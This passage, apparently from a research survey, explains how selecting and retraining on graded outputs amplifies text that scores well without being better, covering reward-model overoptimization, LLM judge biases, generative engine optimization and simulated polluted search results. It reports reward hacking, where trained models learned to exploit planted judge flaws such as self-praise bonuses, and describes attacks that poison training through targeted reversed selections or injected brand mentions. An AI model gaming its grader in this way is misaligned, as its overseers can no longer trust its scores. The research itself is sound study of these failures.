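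Writers also compete with each other for rank, which neither framework captures directly. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and colleagues study publishing games, in which each author chooses what to write, an engine ranks the pages, and authors want as many readers as possible. The game is in equilibrium when no author can gain readers by changing only their own page. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proves that ranking pages by their probability of relevance, the principle behind most search systems, can be suboptimal once authors adapt their pages to it. In some cases, adding randomness to the ranking serves users better.

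In a small example, 60 of 100 readers want a page about dogs and 40 want one about cats. Two authors each write one page. One is excellent on both subjects, and the other is good but writes only about dogs. If the engine always puts the best page first, the excellent author writes about dogs and gets 60 readers, and the readers who want cats find nothing. If the engine instead chooses between two dog pages by coin toss, the excellent author can expect only 30 readers for dogs, so they write about cats and get 40. Every reader then finds a page, though those who want dogs get a slightly worse one. The ranking rule affects which pages get written even though nobody cheats and the engine judges every page correctly.

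### Retraining on the winners

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is the standard treatment of what happens when winners become training data. Its motivating example is Midjourney, which generates four images for each prompt. Users choose one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged images, which developers can use for training. The paper models this process as an idealized loop with three steps per round.

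1. The current model produces K candidates.
2. A selector picks one of them, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. One extra point of reward makes a candidate e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to win.
3. A developer trains the next model on the winners.

The selectors in the paper are people, but the algebra is the same for an AI grader. Let p_t(x) be the share of type x in the model's output after t rounds. Among K candidates, about K·p_t(x) are of type x, and each has weight e^r(x). If K is large, the weights of all the candidates add up to about K·Z_t, where Z_t is the average of e^r over the model's output. The winner is of type x with probability K·p_t(x)·e^r(x) / (K·Z_t). K cancels, and a model that learns its training data perfectly will reproduce these shares:

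p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / Z_t

Each further round multiplies by e^r(x) again and divides by a new average, so after t rounds

p_t(x) = p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)) / (Z_0 · Z_1 · … · Z_{t−1})

The denominator is the same for every type and only makes the shares add up to one. In short, p_t is proportional to p_0·e^(t·r).

Suppose a model's output starts as 70% plain text with r = 0, 25% polished text with r = 1, and 5% gamed text with r = 2. Gamed text scores well with the grader without being better for readers. After one round the three weights are 0.70, 0.25·e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05·e² ≈ 0.37. They add up to 1.75, so the gamed share is 0.37/1.75, or 21%. The last column shows what happens if half of each round's training data comes from the original mix.

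| Round | Plain | Polished | Gamed | Gamed, with half original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 13% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 23% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 31% |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |

Polished text becomes more common at first and then declines. Its reward stays the same, but selection depends on how a text compares with the rest, and by the second round most of the competing texts are gamed.

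Ferbach and colleagues point out that this process is equivalent to a familiar training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer looks for the output distribution π that maximizes

(average of r under π) − β · KL(π, p_0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/p_0(x)) under π. It measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for that movement. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one type of text to another cannot increase the objective, so r(x) − β·log(π(x)/p_0(x)) must be the same for every x. Solving for π gives π(x) proportional to p_0(x)·e^(r(x)/β), which is p_t if β = 1/t.

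Retraining on winners for t rounds has the same effect as reward-based fine-tuning with a regularization strength, β, of 1/t. Developers include this regularization penalty because optimizing a model too strongly for an imperfect reward eventually makes it worse by human judgment, an effect that controlled experiments have measured. When winners are repeatedly used for retraining, β shrinks with every round without anyone choosing its value.

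The paper's main theorem concerns the average of e^r. From one round to the next, it rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that any of the original output earns. As long as some texts score better than others, the average keeps rising. It can't rise past e^(r*), so the variance must eventually vanish, leaving only texts with the top reward. In the example, the average of r itself goes from 0.35 to 0.81, 1.38 and 1.75. Its variance first grows from 0.33 to 0.58, as gamed text becomes common, and then falls to 0.50 and 0.24 on the way to zero. Someone who monitored only the average reward would see steady improvement. This loss of variety also differs from the usual account of model collapse, in which rare content disappears partly through sampling error. Here it would disappear even with unlimited data, because the selection removes it.

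A smaller K slows the process but doesn't change the end result. With two candidates per choice, the gamed share in the example rises to 8%, 13% and then 20% over three rounds, which is roughly the share that one round produces with a large K.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. This reward didn't target a particular class, but the class shares still grew more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A text grader that rewards clarity could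 likewise favor the subjects that are easiest to write about clearly.

### Adding original data

The obvious remedy is to keep some original data in every round. If η is the share of training data that comes from selected output, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η)·p_0(x) + η·p_t(x)·e^r(x)/Z_t

With η = 0.5, the gamed share settles near 41%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed formula that confirms this figure. Original data keep gamed text from taking over completely, but its share still grows to eight times the original. If nine-tenths of the data are original, the gamed share settles at about 7%.

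Ferbach and colleagues proved that the output stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the share of original data exceeds (K − 1)/K, or 75% with four candidates, as at Midjourney. They did not prove that the mixed loop settles down, but Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) did, under the same condition, in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They also found that without original data the outcome is sensitive to the rewards. In the worked example, if the reward of polished text rose from 1 to 2.01, polished text would make up the entire output in the long run and gamed text would vanish. With enough original data, a small change in the rewards changes the result only slightly.

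### Hostile selectors

In the worked example the selection is the problem. It can also be the thing worth protecting, if users' choices improve a model and somebody wants to stop that. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that hires people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences. If a share φ of selections follows a hostile reward s and the rest follows the users' reward r, then for large K

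p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ)·e^r(x)/Z_r + φ·e^s(x)/Z_s]

where Z_r and Z_s are the averages of e^r and e^s. The change in the users' average reward now depends on the variance, as before, and on the covariance between e^r and e^s. If the covariance is positive, because the attackers happen to favor much of what the users like, the users' reward still rises. If it is negative, this guarantee disappears and the reward may fall or oscillate.

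The attacker exploits that result by searching a sample of the users' preference data for the labels whose reversal would make the covariance as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the false preferences close enough to normal ones to avoid detection. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, simulated users liked airplanes best, then cars, and so on down a fixed order. Without an attack, the model produced more and more airplanes. After Wei and Zhang reversed a random 20% of the labels, it still made a reasonable number of airplanes and cars. When they used their algorithm to choose the 20%, it produced mainly horses, ships and other classes near the bottom of the order, and the average reward fell round after round.

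Mixing real pictures into the training data moved the output toward the real collection, in which all ten classes are equally common, but did not bring back the users' preference for airplanes. The update rule explains why, since original data add a fixed quantity of the original mix, which contains no information about what users want, and dilute honest and hostile selections alike. The pull toward the original mix is useful to a developer who wants the text as it was before anyone gamed it. But a developer who relies on users' choices to improve on the original can recover those users' preferences only by removing the hostile selections.

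The experiment assumes favorable conditions for the attacker, who knows the users' preferences well and how often the reversals succeed. Wei and Zhang don't offer evidence that any company carries out such attacks. The difference between random and targeted reversals matters more than these limits, because it makes the share of bad selections a poor measure of the danger. Sellers who all promote the same kind of text resemble the targeted case more than the random one.

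### Relaxing the assumptions

The takeover result assumes one reward that all selectors share. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) instead alternates between two rewards, using the first for a share q of the selections. If the rewards favor clearly different outputs, the model settles on a mixture in which the outputs favored by the first reward make up a share close to q. Suppose that in the worked example four-fifths of selections come from graders that give polished text 1 and everything else 0, and the remaining fifth come from a grader that gives gamed text 2 and everything else 0. The output then settles at about 81% polished and 19% gamed text, and plain text disappears because no grader favors it. Having several graders thus prevents a takeover, but text that fools only one of them remains in the output permanently.

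That protection requires graders whose preferences really differ, and in practice they may also need similar influence. In image experiments by Falahati and colleagues, the output stayed varied when two rewards had equal weight, but it narrowed to nearly a single class when one reward governed 30% of selections or fewer.

Graders can also work in sequence, as when a developer filters text and the public then decides what to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this process, assuming that selected model output eventually far outweighs the original data. If the developer and the public share any top-ranked content, only that content survives. Otherwise, the developer's choice prevails and the public picks among what the developer kept. For web text, this would give whoever runs the first filter more influence than anyone who selects later.

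Assuming fixed preferences is another simplification, since people get used to what they see. When Wei, Xie and colleagues let preferences drift toward the model's output, the final result depended on the starting point. In their CIFAR-10 runs without original data, the model ended up producing over 95% airplanes when users initially preferred airplanes, and it moved toward cats when they initially preferred cats. With 90% original data, both runs stayed close to an equal mix. The theorem that guarantees a single outcome requires more than 99.7% original data when rewards span the same range as in the worked example. Wei and colleagues note that their constants describe the worst case, so the threshold in practice is unknown.

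A grader can drift too, because developers retrain it. Search engines used updates to repair their rankings, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also entrench a mistake. The language model moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, the next reward model learns mostly from those answers, and the error grows. In their small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They prevented it by penalizing the language model for answers that would shift the next reward model in its favor. The method also worked on a small, one-billion-parameter language model.

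Real models also train on other models' output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's. If enough of the data is real, the pair still settles at a single resting point, but more selection no longer always means more reward. In one experiment, the first model's users preferred warm colors and the second's preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 selected pictures to the first model's training data raised its users' reward when at most 30% of the generated data it trained on came from the other model, and lowered it when the share was larger. Many models' outputs mix on the web, so the loop could weaken or reverse a preference there as well as amplify it. Amplification is still more likely if the graders have similar biases.

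The theory also assumes that only the reward determines what survives, whereas real pipelines remove duplicates, balance topics and drop pages for many unrelated reasons. Filtering for unrelated reasons only slows the loop. If the developer picks half of each round's data at random from the model's own output, the gamed share in the example rises to 13%, 27%, 43% and 59% in successive rounds and still ends at 100%. A second filter changes the outcome only if it works against gamed text in particular. Gamed text has an advantage of e over polished text in each round, so polished text wins if the filter removes more than 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of gamed text. The spam classifier of Ntoulas and colleagues, which caught 86% of spam, would be more than enough if gamed text never changed, but writers do change it in the games of Hardt and Tennenholtz. The equations of Ferbach and colleagues leave out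 this response, which is the writers' best one, because selection can multiply an existing type of text but can't create a new one.

Finally, the remedy needs original data that nobody has gamed. A little contamination in a fixed archive does limited harm. If gamed text makes up 10% of the original mix instead of 5%, at the expense of plain text, its share in the model's output settles at 45% instead of 41% when half the training data is original. But the remedy fails if developers keep replacing the "original" half with new crawls of a web that has come to resemble the model's output. That is mathematically the same as picking half the data at random from the model, so gamed text again rises to 59% by the fourth round and eventually takes over.

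## Controlled experiments: what graders prefer and what optimizing against them does

The theory of retraining on winners assumes that some text scores well with a grader without being better for readers. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the researcher controls both the text and the grader.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Testing whether optimizing for a score damages quality requires knowing the true quality at every stage, and paying people for thousands of judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results with the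 gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning (RL), training changes the language model itself until it produces high-scoring answers directly. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold reward:

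best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − c·log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, and a and c are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = a/(2c), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The RL gain peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Suppose that a = 1 and c = 0.25. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak at d = 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, the answer the proxy scores highest out of about 24 million would be no better than a random one by the gold standard. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the shape of the curve. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

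Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training pairs, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in those pairs, and the extra length is just padding. Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though by less than expected.

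Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty, which developers use to limit this damage, only stopped the model earlier along the same curve and did not lead to a better one, though the researchers warn this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

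*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not cure the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more preference data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain over the starting model is at most

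σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log N. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by roughly 41%.

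In the experiments, the highest gold reward followed this square-root-of-log pattern with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). When a third of the labels were wrong, R² fell to about 0.95 to 0.96, and a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. Adding fresh human judgments therefore keeps helping, but each tenfold increase helps less than the one before.

### Training against an LLM judge

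Many developers now train models with rewards from an LLM judge that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, one criterion at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) supplied the reward, and a panel of three frontier models from different companies rechecked the answers. When the weak judge supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and leveled off.

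The researchers then measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The panel members are also models, but the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with each other.

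The rubric's flaws remained even with a more accurate judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalized errors, which invites something close to keyword stuffing. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also much longer and less accurate.

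Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see when a model learned to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, a fixed format, or self-praise. In six of the eight settings (four flaws on each of two datasets), the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the flaw, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

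The model found a flaw sooner when, early in training, the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the account of Goodhart's law in which headings at first tend to appear with careful content.

After training with the self-praise bonus on instruction-following tasks, a model scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it learned also raised its scores from the benchmark's judge. Even research on more robust training has difficulty avoiding model judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger one, and notes that the stronger one is not ground truth either.

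### Surface features with the content held fixed

To find out which features a grader rewards, researchers write two versions of an answer that differ in one respect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Other pairs contained an answer and a padded version almost three times as long. The scores below are the share of choices for the markdown or longer version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer version.

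| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The five judges here differed in how they responded to length, the best-known bias of LLM judges, and formatting had a larger effect on most of them. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

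A preference for formatting is only an error if readers don't share it. Two people shown 30 of Soumik's pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that people liked lists nearly as much as reward models did. They used a larger human sample, with three people judging each of 100 pairs per feature, and tested lists rather than markdown in general. Formatting may therefore help readers to some extent.

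The same study also found clearer errors. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

The training data was partly the cause. In a sample of the human comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had a list, people picked that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn a strong preference from a slight one in its training data. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated positively with a reward model's choices (0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

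Confident wording also raises scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score confident and hedged answers to job interview questions. The hedged versions used phrases like "I think" and "it seems". The confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower, although the content was meant to be equivalent. Hedging may be only a matter of style in an interview, but on a medical page it can be necessary for accuracy. If web graders also score hedged text lower, they give writers a reason to remove warranted doubt. The experiment covered only interviews, so the result may not apply to web pages.

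A more detailed prompt may not solve these problems. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges applied the prompt's criteria in their own way and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Polished writing could then raise a score meant to measure something else. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) even got LLM judges to give top scores to worthless answers.

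### Preference for a judge's own family

LLM judges often give higher scores to answers from their own model or other models by the same developer. Those answers may be better, so the higher scores aren't necessarily biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticizes earlier measurements for confusing bias with a real difference in quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured bias toward its own model family depends on the method used. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, making 9,312 judgments in total. The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that test Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi not at all, but the measure mostly tracked how good each family's answers were. The Yi judge gave its own family's answers 49.7% support,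 while the other judges gave the same answers only 42.1%. The test missed this favoritism because Yi's answers were the weakest.

With the answers held fixed in this way, all four judges favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controls for length, style and quality, including blind human judgments, did not remove the effect. The bias is modest, but the typical gap between neighbors in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was only about one point.

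Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each word or word fragment in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave those in other answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

Newer models also favor their own families in some studies, but not in others. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude models after accounting for quality and length. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such bias for any of three answer generators. The size of the bias evidently depends on the judges and the task, so applying one study's correction to another is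 risky.

### Source bias

Source bias is a grader's tendency to rank machine-written text above human text with the same content, whereas family preference is between texts from different models. Dai and colleagues first demonstrated source bias clearly in 2024, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then ran searches on a collection containing both versions. Neural retrievers, which match queries and pages by learned representations of meaning, tended to rank the machine version higher. Keyword formulas such as BM25 tended to favor the human version.

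*Cocktail*, a benchmark from the same group, extended the test to 16 datasets. The bias appeared again, and neural models that ranked pages more accurately tended to be more biased. *Perplexity Trap*, from 2025, offers a mechanism. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds it unsurprising, and the study found that retrievers built on language models overestimate the relevance of such text. This resembles the familiarity effect that Awuni and colleagues measured, but their experiment is not evidence of source bias because every answer in it was machine-written.

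*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found no evidence of a bias connected with AI-generated text in a preliminary test of LLM judges, although the judges did favor search systems that used LLM rankers. This result and the earlier finding on neural retrievers can both be right, because a prompted judge is a different kind of grader.

Rewriting a passage with a language model also changes its style. The model may remove digressions, repeat the topic in every sentence and correct mistakes, as a careful human editor could. If graders respond to those changes, they are biased toward a style that people can learn, and filtering out all machine-written text would not remove the bias. This also matters for training sets, since the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to identify educational text using an LLM's ratings.

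### Choosing goods and papers

A higher ranking helps a passage little if whoever makes the final decision ignores the order. Laurito and colleagues studied the decision itself in *AI–AI bias* (2025). They collected human-written descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, and had language models describe the same items. They then had a model choose between two items, one described by a human and the other by a model.

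The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, tended to choose the item with the machine-written description. To check whether these descriptions were simply better, a small group of human testers made the same kind of choice, and they generally preferred the machine-written descriptions less strongly than the models did. The relevant evidence is therefore the gap between models and people, which was measured with few people and with models that are now old.

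If the result holds for current shopping agents, a seller could gain sales by having a language model write the product description, without knowing how the agent works. The researchers worry about a "gate tax", in which people must pay for AI writing tools to get fair treatment from AI systems. The incentive to publish machine-written text would also not depend on search rankings, which matters more for the feedback loop than the gate tax does.

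### Rewriting pages for answer engines

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). Their test engine gave GPT-3.5 five web pages from Google's results and had it write an answer with citations. They rewrote one of the pages in one of nine ways and measured its share of the answer's words, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Without rewriting, a page's share was about 19%. Adding quotations raised it to about 27%, a relative gain of 40%, and adding statistics or citations helped nearly as much. Keyword stuffing slightly reduced the share.

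A grader that rewards quotations and statistics could improve the web or fill it with invented ones, depending on whether anyone checks.

However, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto et al., 2025) tested such methods on question answering and product recommendations, in three subject areas each, and found most of them largely ineffective. Many lowered a page's position. Moving a page higher in the list that the engine passes to the model, which is the aim of ordinary SEO, worked much better. Awuni and colleagues' judges were also sensitive to order, picking a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped.

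Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Aggarwal and colleagues counted how many of an answer's words came from a page, while *C-SEO Bench* measured the page's position. Adding quotations to a page can increase the first without improving the second. *C-SEO Bench* also used newer models and included shopping, where a buyer's requirements may matter more than the prose. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

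Competition is the other difference. *C-SEO Bench* varied how many of the competing pages used a method, and the gains shrank as more of them did. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose five equal pages divide an answer, and rewriting makes a page 1.5 times as attractive to the engine. If one page is rewritten, its share rises from 20% to 27% (1.5/5.5). If four are rewritten, each gets 21% and the remaining page falls to 14%. If all five are rewritten, each is back at 20%.

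Real pages don't start out equal, so rewriting all of them can still shift visibility from some to others. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, pages in fifth place more than doubled their visibility, while those in first place lost about 30%.

Sites would keep rewriting their pages even if GEO had little effect when everyone used it. In the example, the last unoptimized page gains by being rewritten, and a page that goes back to its original text loses. Every page therefore ends up optimized even though nobody is better off, and crawlers would collect the rewritten text.

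A seller may also care less about a page's rank than about getting a brand name into the answer. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) added a single unpromotional mention of an invented brand to ordinary articles. In the most favorable condition, the brand appeared in 62.7% of answers to questions that did not mention it. Because the brands were invented, their appearance in answers could not have come from the models' training data. The study changed one article at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if many sellers competed for the same answers.

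### From one grader to the web

Researchers wrote or commissioned almost all the optimized text in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence of how many site owners optimize their own pages. Simulations in which machine-written pages crowd out others in search results can add competitors and repeated rounds, but only a survey of real pages can measure how common the practice is.

The experiments also skip obstacles that a real page would face. Kriplani and Wang assume that the altered article is already in the engine's collection, and in the GEO studies the engine receives the rewritten page directly. Getting into a training corpus is harder still. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, only about one in 80 crawled documents remained after the last step. No study described here ran its optimized text through such a pipeline or trained a model on the output.

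## Simulated webs: rankers, competing writers and machine-written pages

Simulations can show what happens as pages accumulate and their owners keep revising them, but language models usually stand in for the writers and the search engine, and often for the readers.

### When machine-written pages pile up

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver tested what happens to search results as synthetic pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with human-checked answers, and downloaded ten pages for each question from Google's results. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question. They gave it a random selection of the real pages for each new page and told it to work like an SEO specialist and include rare keywords from the originals. Each round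 added one of these pages to each question's pool, so after 20 rounds the pool was two-thirds synthetic.

In each round, a ranker chose the top ten pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. The researchers compared two rankers, GPT-5-nano and BM25. For each word in a query, BM25 counts the word's occurrences on a page, f. For a page of average length, at a common setting, it then adds this to the page's score:

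w · 2.2·f / (f + 1.2)

The weight w is larger for words that few pages contain. One occurrence adds w, two add a total of 1.375·w, and the total never exceeds 2.2·w however often the word is repeated, so keyword stuffing soon has little effect. The score does not depend on whether the page is true.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of the top ten, LLM ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, LLM ranker |
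|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Yu and colleagues write that the LLM ranker consistently showed more synthetic pages than BM25. Their figures support this up to the halfway point but not in the last round, when the two rankers were nearly equal.

Synthetic pages displaced real ones mostly because there were more of them. They made up two-thirds of the pool, so a ranker choosing at random would have filled about two-thirds of the final top ten with them. Their actual share was about 80%, which means that 8 of the 20 synthetic pages reached the top ten, compared with 2 of the 10 real ones. Of the eight real pages that lost their places, the volume of synthetic pages accounts for six or seven, and the rankers' preference for them accounts for only one or two.

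Accuracy held up because the synthetic pages were correct more often than the real ones. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, judged 67% of the synthetic pages correct, compared with 52% of the real pages. Merging several real pages probably helped, since a correct answer on any one of them could carry over to the synthetic page. The changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers call this state "deceptively healthy" and warn of a collapse in diversity, although they counted synthetic pages and did not measure how varied the text was. Still, 20 articles that recombine the same ten sources add no independent evidence, so a system that trusted a claim because many pages agreed on it would count the same sources repeatedly.

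In a second run, GPT-5-nano wrote engaging pages and then replaced names and facts with plausible errors. 38% of these pages were correct. They made up 24% of the top ten under BM25 at the halfway point and 19% at the end, but stayed below 0.1% under the LLM ranker. At most 0.5% of the answers' citations went to misleading pages, though accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

The LLM ranker's success may have had little to do with detecting falsehood. BM25 cannot judge truth, yet it also kept out most of the misleading pages, which would have filled 67% of the places if pages had been chosen at random. It probably did so because of their wording, since the model wrote them without access to the real pages that had supplied the other set with rare keywords. The LLM ranker may likewise have responded to relevance. A competent spammer would write false pages using keywords from the real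 results, but the study did not test such pages.

This simulation didn't retrain any models and gave the page writer no feedback on how its pages ranked. It therefore models the effect of volume, but not writers who adapt or graders that learn from the results.

An earlier simulation, in *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), included one more part of the loop by adding a system's own answers to the collection it searched. It used 200 questions from each of four question sets and five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models first wrote texts without retrieval. In each later round, they answered from retrieved pages, and their answers were added to the collection.

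The first machine-written texts usually improved search results. On one question set, the share of questions with the right answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But from the first round to the tenth, that share, averaged over several search methods, fell by about 21% on one set and 19% on another. Human text ended up with less than 10% of the top 50 places. Volume matters too, since five new texts a round for ten rounds would be enough to fill all 50.

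The accuracy of the models' answers stayed roughly level even as retrieval got worse. By the tenth round, nearly all the top results contained the right answer for questions the model answered correctly, but almost none did for those it got wrong. Pages repeating the model's errors now served as evidence for those errors and outranked the human pages that could have corrected them. By that point, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. Retrieval can therefore entrench mistakes without any change to a model's weights.

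### Writers who compete for rank

The first studies of writers who adapt to rankings used students as the writers. In a ranking competition, each player revises a short document over several rounds, seeing the previous rankings and the other players' texts but not the ranking formula. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, which competed for 30 rounds.

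The models copied the winners, as students had before them. In four-player competitions, students averaged 3.8 distinct documents by the seventh round, and the models averaged slightly fewer, at 3.6 to 3.75. In competitions among five players built on Google's Gemma model, only about half of the documents were distinct by the end.

Copying did not make the winning documents look like spam. Three crowd workers labeled each winner as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, and its score was the number who chose "valid". The models' documents scored between 2.3 and 2.7, compared with roughly 2.1 for the students', although quality fell slightly over the rounds in some competitions. Telling the models not to copy preserved more variety but lowered both quality and relevance, so copying had evidently been spreading good features too.

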